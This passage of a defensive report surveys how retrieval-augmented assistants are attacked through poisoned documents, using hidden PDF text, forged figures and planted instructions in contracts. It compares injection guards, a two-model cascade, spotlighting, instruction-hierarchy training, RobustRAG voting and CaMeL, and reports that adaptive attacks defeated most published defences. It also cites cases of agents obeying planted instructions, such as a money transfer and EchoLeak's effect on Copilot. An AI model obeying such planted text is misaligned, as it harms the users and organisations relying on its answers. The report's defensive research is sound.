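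The researchers calculated two scores for 24 models. Robustness is the share of examples in which the model gives an acceptable answer to the original question and to every version with a damaged question or scan. Context grounding is how often the model declines to answer when the report is missing or irrelevant.

| Model | Robustness | Context grounding | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
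| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Palmyra-Fin | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.46 |

OpenAI's o3-mini was the best at answering despite damaged input, but it failed to decline in 41% of the cases where it should have. Both results plausibly come from a tendency to guess. A model that guesses what a garbled question means will often help an analyst who has uploaded the right report, but it may also guess when the analyst has uploaded the wrong one. The trade-off is not inevitable, since Qwen2.5-32B did fairly well on both scores and Phi-3-mini did badly on both. Kamble and colleagues say the link needs more research.

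o3-mini also scored lower on grounding when asked to write a text such as a blog post (0.27) than when asked plain questions (0.63). A bank could therefore have its assistant answer the factual question first and then draft the text.

The combined score weights grounding more heavily than robustness. With R for robustness and G for grounding, it is

1.25 × R × G / (0.25 × G + R)

Kamble and colleagues work for Writer, the company that makes Palmyra-Fin, which ranked first. With equal weights, Qwen2.5-32B would score 0.82 and Palmyra-Fin 0.81. A preference for refusing over guessing is reasonable in finance, but a lead of 0.01 on 220 examples is too small to justify choosing either model. The judge was another Qwen model, which is a further reason not to rely on small differences.

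FailSafeQA is useful to a bank for testing how a model handles careless questions and bad scans, but a high grounding score does not show that the model will reject a forged report. A model that declines only when a document lacks the answer will still answer from a forged report that contains one.

Other quality scores can also be high when answers are not grounded in the documents. *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Deußer, Pillai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about the rulebooks of Abu Dhabi's financial centre. The researchers scored answers with RePASs, which measures whether the passages support an answer and whether the answer covers the obligations in them. A model that received no passages scored within 0.011 of the full system, although its answers cited nothing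 and misstated obligations. The improvement from training models on the Abu Dhabi rules also did not carry over to Australian case law. A bank should therefore be wary of a score measured on another country's rules, even when the task sounds the same.

### Few attack tests on financial documents

*AdversaRiskQA* (Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an attack by putting a false statement in the user's question. It has 200 questions on health and 100 each on finance and law, and a model passes a question if its answer would let the reader see that the statement is false. GPT-5 passed 90.2% on average, but only 82% (41 of 50) of the advanced finance questions.

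The definition of failure is strict. One question begins with a false claim about how to measure solvency, then asks what a high debt-to-equity ratio indicates. All six models failed it, but a model could explain the ratio correctly without mentioning the claim. When the researchers removed the questions that had produced invalid answers, Qwen3-Next-80B rose from 73.3% to 94.7% and overtook GPT-5, at 91.4%. GPT-5 may also have had an advantage because it helped to write the questions and a smaller version of it judged the answers.

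Published tests of poisoned documents in financial question answering are scarce. Most finance tests involve agents that approve or carry out transactions. *FinVault* (2026) attacks such agents with injected commands, role play, impersonated authorities and emotional appeals, but not with altered filings. *FinHarness* (2026) includes fabricated documents. Its defence lowered the success rate of attacks using these documents by 25 percentage points but raised that of direct injection by 16.7 points, in a single run without adaptive attacks. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, mentions deceptive news articles as a form of prompt injection and describes such attacks as brittle against simple filters.

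A bank therefore has no published rate to apply to a forged policy or an altered annual report. It can adapt the medical method with little work by changing one figure in a copy of a company's report and asking questions that depend on that figure. The company's genuine filing is public, so the testers already have the correct answers.

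## Screening documents before the model reads them

If a bank keeps an altered annual report out of its index, the report can't affect its model's answers. Builders can check a document at several points before the model reads it, from controlling who may upload it to having a person approve its release. They need to know what each check misses, because later checks, and finally the reader, have to catch it.

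### Restricting who can add documents

The inventory of sources shows who can write to the corpus, and the easiest defence is to let fewer people do so. A hospital can limit upload rights to two or three people, require a second person to approve each upload, and stop its software from indexing shared folders automatically. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives examples of routes to close, such as a customer's support ticket or a shared drive that an attacker can write to.

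The restrictions should cover the index as well as the documents. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) deals with attackers who alter a document's stored vector but not its text. The altered vector can make the search return the document for the wrong questions, and reading the document won't reveal the change.

Upload restrictions keep strangers and most staff from adding documents, but they give a contract review tool almost no protection. They also don't stop an authorised person with a motive, an intruder in a supplier's systems, or a colleague who pastes text from a website into an internal report.

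### Recording origin and version

Each document needs a record of who supplied it, who approved it, which edition it is and when that edition takes effect. The record should also include a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. The system can then reject any file whose hash is not on the approved list.

A master's thesis on UK building rules, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), tested such a list. The list raised the share of attacked questions that the system answered correctly from about 42% to 86%, with no measurable loss of accuracy on a clean corpus. In one run, none of the 2,876 passages that reached the model came from the 360 planted documents.

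A few planted claims still got through. LightRAG, the software used in the thesis, also summarises the corpus as a network of linked facts, and it had built this network before the filter acted. The filter blocked the forged passages but not the summaries LightRAG had written from them. Builders should therefore apply the list before indexing and rebuild any summaries after removing a document.

The list also can't distinguish a forged amendment from a genuine one that nobody has registered yet, so someone has to confirm new editions with the issuer. Recording the edition helps the reader only if the model receives it. In He's tests without an attacker, two larger versions of the index each led the system, on one of five questions, to present a rule as current before it was in force. The passages didn't include their edition. A hospital could add the edition and effective date to every passage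 and exclude superseded guidelines from the search by default.

Suppliers can also sign their files cryptographically, which lets a hospital detect changes made after signing. But an insider with a valid key can change a figure before signing the file, as Patil (2026) points out in *RAGShield*.

### Removing hidden text

Text in a file can be invisible on the page for many reasons. *PhantomLint* (2025) describes several, including transparent lettering, switched-off layers and placement outside the visible area. Software can remove much of this hidden text, along with comments and metadata that the answers don't need.

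Guo and Wei found that removing hidden text from their imitation social media pages lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) from 24.9% to 13.1%. This did little against instructions written with invisible characters, but a separate step that standardises characters lowered the ASR for those from 23.2% to 7.8%. Combining both steps with a rule that every sentence of the answer must cite a source lowered the average ASR to 4.7%. About half of the attacks that still succeeded used visible instructions.

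PDFs are harder to clean because they store a page's appearance separately from the information software uses to extract its text. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, found 25 ways to make the extracted text differ from the displayed page. Eleven of them hide text. The other 14 change the extracted wording or order of visible text, so a page can display the word "safe" while the software extracts "fraud", and a filter for hidden text has nothing to remove. Each of the seven commercial services they tested was vulnerable to at least 12 of the 25 methods.

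The strongest defence is to turn each page into an image and read the text from that, so the model receives what a person would see. It has to apply to every page. Google's Gemini web chat resisted all 25 methods in documents of up to 80 pages, but 21 of them worked in a 120-page document. This is consistent with Gemini switching to ordinary text extraction for long files, and the user gets no notice of it.

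Reading an academic paper's pages as images took over 20 seconds in Liu and Ming's tests, while their scanner for suspicious PDF structures took under 0.3 seconds. At 20 seconds each, a hospital's 10,000 documents would take about 56 hours on one machine, which is reasonable for a library that changes slowly. A bank that receives thousands of invoices a day might run the scanner first and read only the flagged files as images. The scanner flagged unusual fonts in 6.8% of ordinary academic papers, so a flag alone isn't evidence of an attack.

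These checks have to run before text extraction, which discards fonts, positions and layers. In *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026), the guard PromptGuard missed most hidden instructions when it received only the extracted text. A detector that also used the file's structure correctly classified 95.9% of a balanced test set. But the test files were one-page, program-generated PDFs, and real guidelines and contracts are much more varied.

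### Choosing a guard

A guard scores each passage, and the system blocks or holds those that score above a threshold. Guards are usually small models that need little compute. Suppliers advertise them with high scores on public tests, but those test scores are a poor basis for choosing a guard.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen guards on text that AI agents receive from tools such as calendars and customer databases. Their false positive rates, the share of harmless outputs each flagged, ranged from 0% to 93%. One guard, PIGuard, classified the message "Password updated" as an attack with complete confidence. At a threshold that allowed 1% false positives, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in the BIPIA suite but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, a test suite for agents. Its developers had trained it on 1,116 BIPIA examples.

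Horizon Labs' guard did best on both agent suites, catching 82% of attacks on one and 100% on the other at the same setting. At its normal threshold, it flagged fewer than 1% of harmless outputs. But it flagged 15% of clean contracts in the legal study described below, so strong results may not carry over to another type of document.

Guards can also block harmless documents about security. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports that a guard with a nearly perfect overall score still blocked about a third of a set of harmless texts chosen to resemble attacks. Such a guard might reject a hospital's own policy on phishing emails. Before buying a guard, the hospital should test it on its existing library, where nearly every flag will be a false alarm.

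### Eleven guards on legal contracts

Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, tested eleven freely available guards on 683 private commercial contracts and 510 public ones filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They first ran the guards on the clean contracts, splitting each contract into passages, usually of 512 tokens, and counting it as flagged if the guard flagged any passage.

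They then inserted short texts into copies of 60 contracts from each collection. Nine told an automated reviewer how to answer a question about service-level commitments, for example by reporting that the contract contained none. Three claimed that lawyers had already settled the matter. The last two were harmless controls, an ordinary clause about notices and a request that AI reviewers mention the contract's effective date.

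The researchers compared each altered contract with its own clean original. In the last two columns of this table, 1 means that the guard always scored the altered contract higher than the original, and 0.5 is the result expected by chance.

| Guard | Clean private contracts flagged | Clean public contracts flagged | Attack against original, private | Harmless edit against original, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
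| DistilBERT | 92.39% | 100.00% | 0.681 | 0.354 |
| deepset | 91.36% | 100.00% | 0.828 | 0.717 |
| TestSavant | 78.62% | 78.04% | 0.476 | 0.442 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 60.61% | 42.55% | 0.369 | 0.358 |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 17.42% | 6.08% | 0.702 | 0.546 |
| Horizon Labs | 15.37% | 11.76% | 0.898 | 0.833 |
| PIGuard | 8.64% | 11.96% | 0.700 | 0.533 |
| Wolf Defender | 4.98% | 4.12% | 0.648 | 0.442 |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 1.02% | 0.20% | 0.729 | 0.625 |
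| ProtectAI v1 | 0.59% | 2.35% | 0.504 | 0.500 |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.513 | 0.550 |

Four guards flagged so many clean contracts that their warnings would be useless. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms, but it separated attacked contracts from clean ones no better than chance. Horizon Labs has the best result in the fourth column, but much of its apparent skill came from reacting to any edit, since it also scored most harmlessly edited contracts above their originals.

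For comparison, the researchers wrote five simple text patterns for well-known injection phrases. The patterns flagged two of the 683 private contracts and none of the public ones, and caught two of the nine attack texts (22%). No guard beat them on both false alarms and detection. Goh and colleagues recommend that hospitals screen for known signatures, but a counterparty can avoid a known phrase by rewording it.

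### Why the guards failed

Long documents make false alarms more likely. If a guard wrongly flags a share f of harmless passages, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags a clean document of n passages is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The median contract in the study had 13 passages. A guard that wrongly flagged 1% of passages would flag about 12% of such contracts, and one that wrongly flagged 5% would flag almost half. These estimates assume that errors within a contract are independent, which is not really true, but they show why a supplier's false positive rate for short messages doesn't apply to whole documents.

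Contracts are also full of commands to pay, deliver and notify, and a few now contain legitimate requests to AI reviewers. A guard trained on chat messages may have learned to treat commands as suspicious. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Replacing "must" with the more legal "shall" barely changed most guards' scores, but a standard legal phrase that gives one clause priority over the others raised ProtectAI v2's score about as much as a textbook injection phrase did. By contrast, deepset and DistilBERT flagged almost any contract text longer than about 24 tokens. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which a guard flagged nearly every document from outside the field it was trained on.

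Heimann and colleagues built 504 sentences that varied what an instruction does separately from how it is worded, to test which of these guards respond to. Wolf Defender did best, flagging harmful instructions 28 percentage points more often than harmless ones in the same style. Horizon Labs flagged the harmful ones slightly less often than the harmless ones. But adding the textbook injection phrase to a sentence raised the scores of both Prompt Guard 2 models by about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

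Surrounding text can also make a short attack harder to detect. ProtectAI v1 detected three of the four attacks written in the style of a chat prompt when it received them alone, but flagged only 2% of the contracts that contained them. Screening shorter passages might reduce this effect, but would give the guard more passages to flag by mistake. It also wouldn't help with most attacks in contract language. Wolf Defender and the larger Prompt Guard 2 detected none of the five attacks of this kind, even without surrounding text.

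The results also depended on the subject of the attack. When the researchers changed the review question from service levels to confidentiality, ProtectAI v2's score on the private contracts rose from 0.369 to 0.765, and deepset's fell from 0.828 to 0.631. A law firm would have to test a guard on several of the questions its lawyers ask.

### A cascade of two language models

General language models did much better as guards. The researchers asked two Anthropic models, the cheap Claude Haiku 4.5 and the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, whether a passage contained text planted to manipulate an automated reader. Opus gave every attacked private contract a higher score than its clean original, and Haiku did so for almost every one.

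In the cascade, Haiku reads every passage and Opus checks only the ones that Haiku flags. The cascade caught 90.0% of the attacks that gave instructions, raised no false alarms on clean private contracts, and cost 6.5 times less than using Opus for everything. A harmless request to mention the effective date triggered a flag from Haiku in 80% of the contracts that contained it, but Opus cleared every one of these flags.

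All three researchers work for Ivo AI, a contract review company, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. The private contracts come from a live contract review service. The researchers released their attack texts and prompts, so others can repeat the work on the public contracts.

The attacks were not adapted to the cascade either. An attacker who knows the design only has to get past Haiku, because Opus never receives what Haiku lets through. Both models also read the hostile text, so an attacker could address instructions to them. A language-model filter can even do damage, as MPIB's passage filter did with one medical model. A firm should have someone try to defeat the cascade before relying on the 90% figure.

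### An example with 1,000 contracts

Suppose a law firm screens 1,000 contracts, of which 10 contain planted instructions. The table compares the cascade with Haiku alone, set to flag a passage only when it is at least 95% confident. At that setting, Haiku caught 84.4% of the attacks, with a false positive rate of 0.53%. The last row is for the Horizon Labs guard, which caught 38.0% of the attacks with its threshold set to allow 1% false positives.

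| Screening method | Attacks caught, of 10 | Attacks missed | False alarms, of 990 clean contracts | Share of flags that are real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 9.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 100% |
| Haiku with a threshold | 8.4 | 1.6 | 5.2 | 62% |
| Horizon Labs guard | 3.8 | 6.2 | 9.9 | 28% |

The last column depends heavily on how common attacks are. With p for the share of contracts attacked, r for the share of attacks caught and f for the false positive rate, it equals

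p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

If only one contract in 1,000 were attacked, the share of contracts flagged by Haiku with a threshold that contained real attacks would fall from 62% to 14%. Lawyers would review about six false alarms for every real attack, which is still manageable. With DistilBERT's normal settings, they would review more than 900 false alarms for every real attack.

Harmless notes to AI reviewers would widen the gap. Haiku with a threshold flagged the request for the effective date 65% of the time, so if 50 of the clean contracts contained such a request, it would raise about 33 false alarms on those contracts alone.

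The margin of error for the cascade's false positive rate of zero depends on how many contracts were tested, which is unclear. Haiku's published false positive rates without a threshold, 1.67% and 5.00%, correspond to one and three contracts out of 60, but to no whole number out of 683 or 510. If the cascade's rate also comes from 60 contracts, the true rate could be as high as 4.9%, or 48 false alarms in this example. If it comes from all 683, the upper limit is about 0.44%, or four false alarms. The firm can resolve this uncertainty by running the cascade on a few hundred of its own old contracts.

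### False authority and plain falsehoods

Nearly every guard missed the three texts claiming that lawyers had already settled the matter. Only Prompt Guard 1 recognised any of them in isolation. It recognised one, but within contracts it flagged that text no more often than harmless clauses. The texts only state that somebody approved the terms or moved them to a side letter, which is normal in a contract, so they contain no order for a guard to detect.

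The language models caught some of these claims. Haiku caught more than Opus, which applied a stricter standard, so in the cascade Opus can reject a correct flag from Haiku. A firm that worries about false claims of approval could send all of Haiku's flags of this type to a lawyer instead of to Opus.

A forged leaflet is even harder to detect, because it may contain only ordinary medical statements. *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes poisoned documents that call the correct answer outdated, explain why it supposedly changed, and cite several invented authorities. Xu and colleagues note that many defences look for unusual text, while recent attacks use fluent text that fits the corpus.

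Checking claims against other sources can help, but comparing whole passages is not enough. Patil found that changing a tax deduction from $15,000 to $65,000 left the passage's vector almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9998. Patil's system, RAGShield, extracts each figure, works out what it refers to, and compares it with the same figure elsewhere in the corpus. It also flags changes made at unexpected times, since US tax figures change on a known schedule. In a test on five official tax publications, RAGShield caught all 430 altered figures, while a comparison of vectors missed 82%.

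The test favoured the method because Patil altered only figures that appeared in at least two places, and 86 of the 199 distinct figures in the corpus did. In another test, three of seven evasion strategies worked, including spelling numbers out as words. The false positive test used 100 Wikipedia passages with no government figures, so it doesn't measure how often the system would flag a genuine update.

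A hospital could build a similar check for doses. If four documents give a starting dose of 5 mg and a new leaflet gives 50 mg, software can hold back the leaflet. For a rare drug with only one leaflet, the hospital needs a reference dose from outside the corpus, obtained from the manufacturer or the national regulator. A law firm can check many claims against the rest of the contract. For instance, if a clause states that the contract has no service levels, the firm can search the other clauses for them.

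### Quarantine and human review

A flagged document should stay out of the index until someone decides what to do with it. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) applies a similar idea to continuously changing corpora, limiting new documents' exposure to searches while they are provisional. A hospital could hold every external document for a day to give its checks time to finish and its staff time to notice an unexpected delivery.

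The reviewer should see the page as an image beside the extracted text, with the flagged passage marked and the reason for the flag shown. This view makes hidden instructions easy to recognise, but it doesn't expose a false dose, which looks the same in the image and the text. Someone with the right expertise has to compare the dose with the issuer's own copy, which they should get through a contact or website they already know and not through a link in the document.

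Delays can also harm patients. If a guard flags a genuine safety notice about a drug, pharmacists will keep getting answers based on the old advice. The hospital therefore needs a fast route for urgent notices, in which a pharmacist confirms the notice by phoning the issuer or checking its website. Attackers also use false urgency, so the fast route should still include that confirmation.

For contract tools, Heimann and colleagues recommend warning the lawyer instead of blocking the review, but they add that too many false alarms would make lawyers stop paying attention to the warnings. They also point out that guards may flag longer or more heavily formatted contracts more often, so some clients could get slower service for reasons unrelated to risk.

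Whoever releases a document should record their name and what they compared it with. If a leaflet turns out to be forged, the hospital can find every other document that came from the same supplier or passed the same inadequate check.

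## Making the answering step resist poisoned documents

A poisoned document that gets past screening reaches the model in the same prompt as the genuine passages. Builders can still limit its effect by marking retrieved text as data, choosing a model trained to give such text less authority, having the model answer from each passage separately, or preventing the model that reads documents from deciding what to do next.

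Marking and training target planted instructions, so they do little against a forged leaflet that contains only false statements. Taking a vote among separate answers can keep such a leaflet from determining the result if enough genuine passages cover the same question.

### Marking retrieved text as data

In 2024, Microsoft researchers described a method called spotlighting. The program that assembles the prompt marks every retrieved passage, and the standing instructions tell the model never to obey anything inside the marks. The simplest version puts a delimiter before and after the passage. Another inserts a special character between the words, so every part of the passage carries the mark. A third encodes the whole passage, and the model decodes it while reading.

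The first two versions only lengthen the prompt, but encoding needs a model that can decode long passages without mistakes, which is a serious drawback for a tool that reports doses. All three rely on the model to respect the marks, even though the marks are just more tokens in the same sequence.

A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's question after the retrieved text. Both methods are easy to try, but a hospital should test the exact wording on its own model, because stricter standing instructions made some models perform worse in the MPIB tests.

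### Training the model to rank instructions

OpenAI's researchers trained a model to follow the instruction hierarchy, which gives third-party text the lowest priority. They planted instructions in text such as search results and trained the model to give the answer it would have given without those instructions.

SecAlign, from researchers at Berkeley and Meta, trains a model on pairs of answers. Each training example has a user's request and data with an unrelated instruction planted in it. One answer carries out the user's request and the other carries out the planted instruction. Training makes the first more likely and the second less likely. Meta SecAlign applies the method to openly available models.

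Training adds almost nothing to the cost of each answer, but someone has to repeat it for every new model. It also relies on future attacks resembling the training examples. A hospital that rents a model gets whatever training the supplier chose, but it can still check where its own software puts the retrieved passages. If the software pastes them into the same message as the pharmacist's question, the model may give a stranger's text the same authority as the pharmacist's. Most suppliers offer a separate place for tool results or documents.

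Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTMI*, tried to change how much a model trusts what it reads by strengthening or weakening a pattern they found in its internal activations. In one example, an agent refused a planted instruction to transfer money when they lowered its trust and obeyed when they raised it. They applied the change to every user message and tool output, so lowering trust would make the model distrust a hospital's real guideline as much as a forged one, leaving it of little use to a pharmacist.

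### Adaptive attacks on published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., October 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to them. Ten target prompt injection, and two target jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden content out of a model. The researchers used automated search and training methods with large amounts of computing power, and also ran a contest with more than 500 people.

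Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching had attack success rates as low as 1% with a standard set of fixed attacks, but above 95% with adaptive ones. Meta SecAlign's rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three guards also failed more than 90% of the time, and a fourth, PIGuard, was the most resistant but still failed 71% of the time.

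Most of these tests involved agents that use tools. The test of StruQ, a training method related to SecAlign, was closer to question answering, because the attacker only had to replace the correct answer with a chosen phrase. The attack worked in every case the researchers tried.

The percentages aren't comparable across defences, because the researchers tested them on different tasks. They also don't measure how much effort a real attack would take, since the researchers deliberately put no tight limit on computing power. Someone forging a drug leaflet usually can't try thousands of drafts on the hospital's own system or see its guard's scores. These limits make an attack harder, but perhaps not hard enough to prevent it. MELON, a defence that relies on a test prompt the attacker isn't supposed to know, failed 76% of the time against an attacker with no knowledge of its design and 95% of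 the time against one who knew it. On a selected set of scenarios, human participants with limited information collectively succeeded in every one, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

Nasr and colleagues still consider guards useful against unsophisticated attacks, and marking and training are probably useful against them too. An approver shouldn't accept a near-zero success rate for fixed attacks as evidence that a defence will stop a determined attacker. The study did not include RobustRAG or CaMeL, the two designs described below, so its results aren't evidence for or against them.

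### What developers report for their own models

Some developers now publish results for adaptive attacks and state how many attempts the attacker had. The results below all come from agents that used tools, not from systems that only answer questions from documents.

| Model | Published | Task | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Coding in a constrained environment | 200 | 0% |
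| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Operating a computer screen | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Operating a computer screen | 200 | 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026 | Reading outside text through tools | Rate per attempt | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | August 2026 | Reading outside text through tools | Rate per attempt | 3.32% |
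| GPT-5.6 Luna | August 2026 | Reading outside text through tools | Rate per attempt | 2.94% |

The Opus 4.6 figures, which VentureBeat took from Anthropic's own report, show why the number of attempts matters. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would reach 79% after eight attempts. The actual rate was still slightly below 79% after 200 attempts, so some scenarios must have resisted much better than others. A buyer therefore can't calculate the long-run risk from a single-attempt rate.

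Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reported the 0.41% result for Fable 5, an improvement on 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. If 0.41% is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, an attacker who made 200 attempts per scenario would still average about 0.8 successes in each. A buyer should ask the supplier whether such a rate is a share of attempts or of scenarios.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* explains that OpenAI's tests cover instructions in emails, web pages, uploaded files and other tool output. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and roughly 75 times as often on indirect ones. The indirect rate is the relevant one for a tool that reads documents.

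Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test it includes, without the safeguards that Anthropic adds in production. In the same summary, Anthropic warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. OpenAI reports that agents handle harmful requests more safely with GPT-6 Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, but a harmful request from a user is a different problem from an instruction planted in a document. In a note on the alignment tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI also cautions that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

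The evidence for Google is older. In 2025, adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues succeeded more than 90% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro protected by Google's Model Armor guard. A bank that uses a current Gemini model should ask Google for a newer figure, including the task and number of attempts it is based on.

These reports suggest that resistance to planted instructions is improving, but they don't measure whether a model will repeat a false dose from a forged leaflet. The MedMisBench results for GPT-5.4 and its rivals show that false statements can still mislead 2026 models.

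### Answering from each passage separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, a defence that limits the influence of each passage, whether it contains instructions or misleading evidence. The search returns ten passages as usual. The model answers the question ten times, each time from one passage alone, and outputs "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help. A program then combines the answers. A poisoned passage can corrupt the answer based on it but not the other nine.

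#### A vote with ten passages

Combining the answers is easiest when the question has fixed options. Suppose the pharmacist asks whether fluconazole strengthens warfarin's effect, and the program takes a vote between yes and no. Let w be the number of clean passages that support the leading answer, r the number that support the second answer, and m the number of poisoned passages. The poisoned passages can add at most m votes to the second answer, so the result cannot change if

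w − r > m

In the invented cases below, the correct answer is yes, and every poisoned passage produces a no vote. One or two of the ten passages are poisoned, leaving nine or eight clean ones.

| Poisoned passages | Clean votes, yes–no | Clean passages that don't help | Final vote, yes–no | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7–0 | 2 | 7–1 | Yes, and no poisoned passage could change it |
| 2 | 6–0 | 2 | 6–2 | Yes, and no two poisoned passages could change it |
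| 1 | 5–3 | 1 | 5–4 | Yes, by one vote |
| 2 | 5–3 | 0 | 5–5 | Tie |
| 1 | 1–0 | 8 | 1–1 | Tie |
| 2 | 1–0 | 7 | 1–2 | No, so the false answer wins |

When six or seven clean passages agree, one or two forgeries don't change the result of the vote, however persuasive they are. Forgeries can change it more easily when clean passages disagree, perhaps because the library still contains an old guideline, or when only one genuine passage covers a rarely used drug.

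The guarantee is only that the result won't change, not that it is right. If most of the clean passages are out of date, the vote will reliably produce the outdated answer.

It also depends on counting the poisoned passages correctly. A long forged document may provide several of the ten passages, and each would get a vote. Builders could allow one vote per document, or one per supplier if they worry about an intruder in a supplier's systems.

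#### Combining written answers

Most questions don't have fixed options, and a program that counts matching answers would treat "test early" and "arrange an early blood test" as different. Xiang and colleagues offer two solutions. The first extracts keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and asks the model to write a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages.

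The second version combines the answers one token at a time. The model predicts the next token separately for each passage, and the program adds up the probabilities. Since a probability can't exceed 1, each poisoned passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. If the leading token isn't far enough ahead, the program can use the token the model would have chosen without any documents. This version requires access to the model's token probabilities, which a supplier may not provide.

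In the settings used for short answers, a keyword enters the final prompt if it appears in at least a fifth of the answers generated from ten passages. Two poisoned passages that agree can therefore always get a word into the prompt, and a single one can do so if five or fewer passages produce an answer. A higher threshold would keep out more planted words, but also more genuine ones.

#### Results and costs

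Xiang and colleagues tested the method with ten passages from Google Search, one of them poisoned. With no attack, the small model Mistral-7B answered 71% of 100 short questions about recent news correctly with keyword voting and 69% with the ordinary system. For 38% of the questions, they could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever the poisoned passage contained.

Keyword voting did better than its guaranteed 38% against the attacks tested. With planted instructions, it answered 72% of the questions correctly, compared with 5% for the ordinary system. With false statements, the figures were 72% and 16%. The guaranteed figure is lower because it covers every possible attack. It fell to zero when five of the ten passages were poisoned.

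The models in these tests date from 2023, and newer ones might extract better answers from each passage. The method runs ten prompts, but answers took only 1.16 to 3.65 times as long because each prompt is short. Quality fell more when the models wrote longer texts. When Mistral wrote short biographies without an attack, its score dropped from 78.4 out of 100 to 64.8 with the keyword method and 71.2 with the token method.

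Separate answers also work poorly for questions that require more than one passage. One passage may explain that fluconazole strengthens warfarin's effect, while another explains when to repeat the blood test, and the pharmacist needs both. Putting two or three passages in each group would help the model combine them, but one poisoned passage would then spoil its whole group. With five groups of two, two forgeries in different groups could control two of the five votes. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting a complex question into simpler ones, but they did not test this.

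#### Contracts from one counterparty

Voting doesn't protect a contract review tool, because every passage comes from the same interested party. Reading the passages separately can still help if the program combines the answers differently. Suppose a lawyer asks whether a contract contains any service-level commitments. The tool can ask the model about each clause separately and show the lawyer every clause that produced a yes. An instruction in clause 30 to report that there are no commitments can't suppress the yes from clause 12, because the model never reads the two together.

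The counterparty could make the tool flag extra clauses, but the lawyer would see them and could dismiss them. A more serious weakness is that one clause often changes the meaning of another, for example through a definition, so the lawyer still has to read the flagged clauses in context.

### Separating reading from decisions

CaMeL, which researchers from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, is designed for agents that act on a user's behalf, such as an assistant that pays a supplier's invoice for a bank employee. CaMeL extends Willison's earlier idea of giving one model access to tools and having another read untrusted text.

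1. A planning model reads only the employee's request and writes a short program: find the invoice, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment.
2. A reading model extracts the two values from the invoice. It has no access to any tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and records that both values came from the invoice.
4. Before the payment, the software checks a rule that the bank wrote in advance, such as allowing payments only to accounts in its supplier register.

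If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to email the customer list to a stranger, the system won't send the email, because the plan has no such step and the model that reads the invoice can't add one. This protection works even if nobody recognises the attack, but it assumes that the employee's request is honest, the software has no flaws, and the bank's rules cover the dangerous actions.

The reading model can still return a false value. If the invoice overstates the amount due, the system pays the right supplier too much unless another rule checks the amount against the purchase order. The refund cases described earlier depend on the same weakness.

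This separation has several drawbacks. Builders have to write and maintain the rules, and each task needs more model calls. The planning model can't respond to what the documents contain, so a request such as "do whatever this email asks" doesn't fit the design. If too many actions need an employee's approval, the employee may start approving them without reading.

Simpler versions follow the same principle. A program can restrict the reading model's output to a yes or no, a number or a choice from a list, so that the model cannot pass planted instructions on to later steps. It can also stop the model from using tools once it has read an outside document.

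### When the only output is an answer

The pharmacist's assistant has few actions to control, because it always searches the library, reads the passages and shows an answer. Separation can stop a poisoned document from making the assistant change a patient's record or send data to an outsider, as EchoLeak made Copilot do. Those protections are worth having, but the forged leaflet does its damage when the assistant shows the pharmacist what the documents contain, which the hospital has to allow.

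Xu and colleagues also argue that detecting injections and training models can reduce harmful behaviour once a passage has reached the model, but that neither prevents corpus poisoning by itself. Builders can add three further checks for false statements, each of which catches some errors.

#### Exact quotation

The standing instructions can require the model to support every important claim with a sentence copied from a named passage. Ordinary software then searches the stored text for that sentence and rejects the answer if it isn't there. The model shouldn't do this check itself, because it could repeat its mistake.

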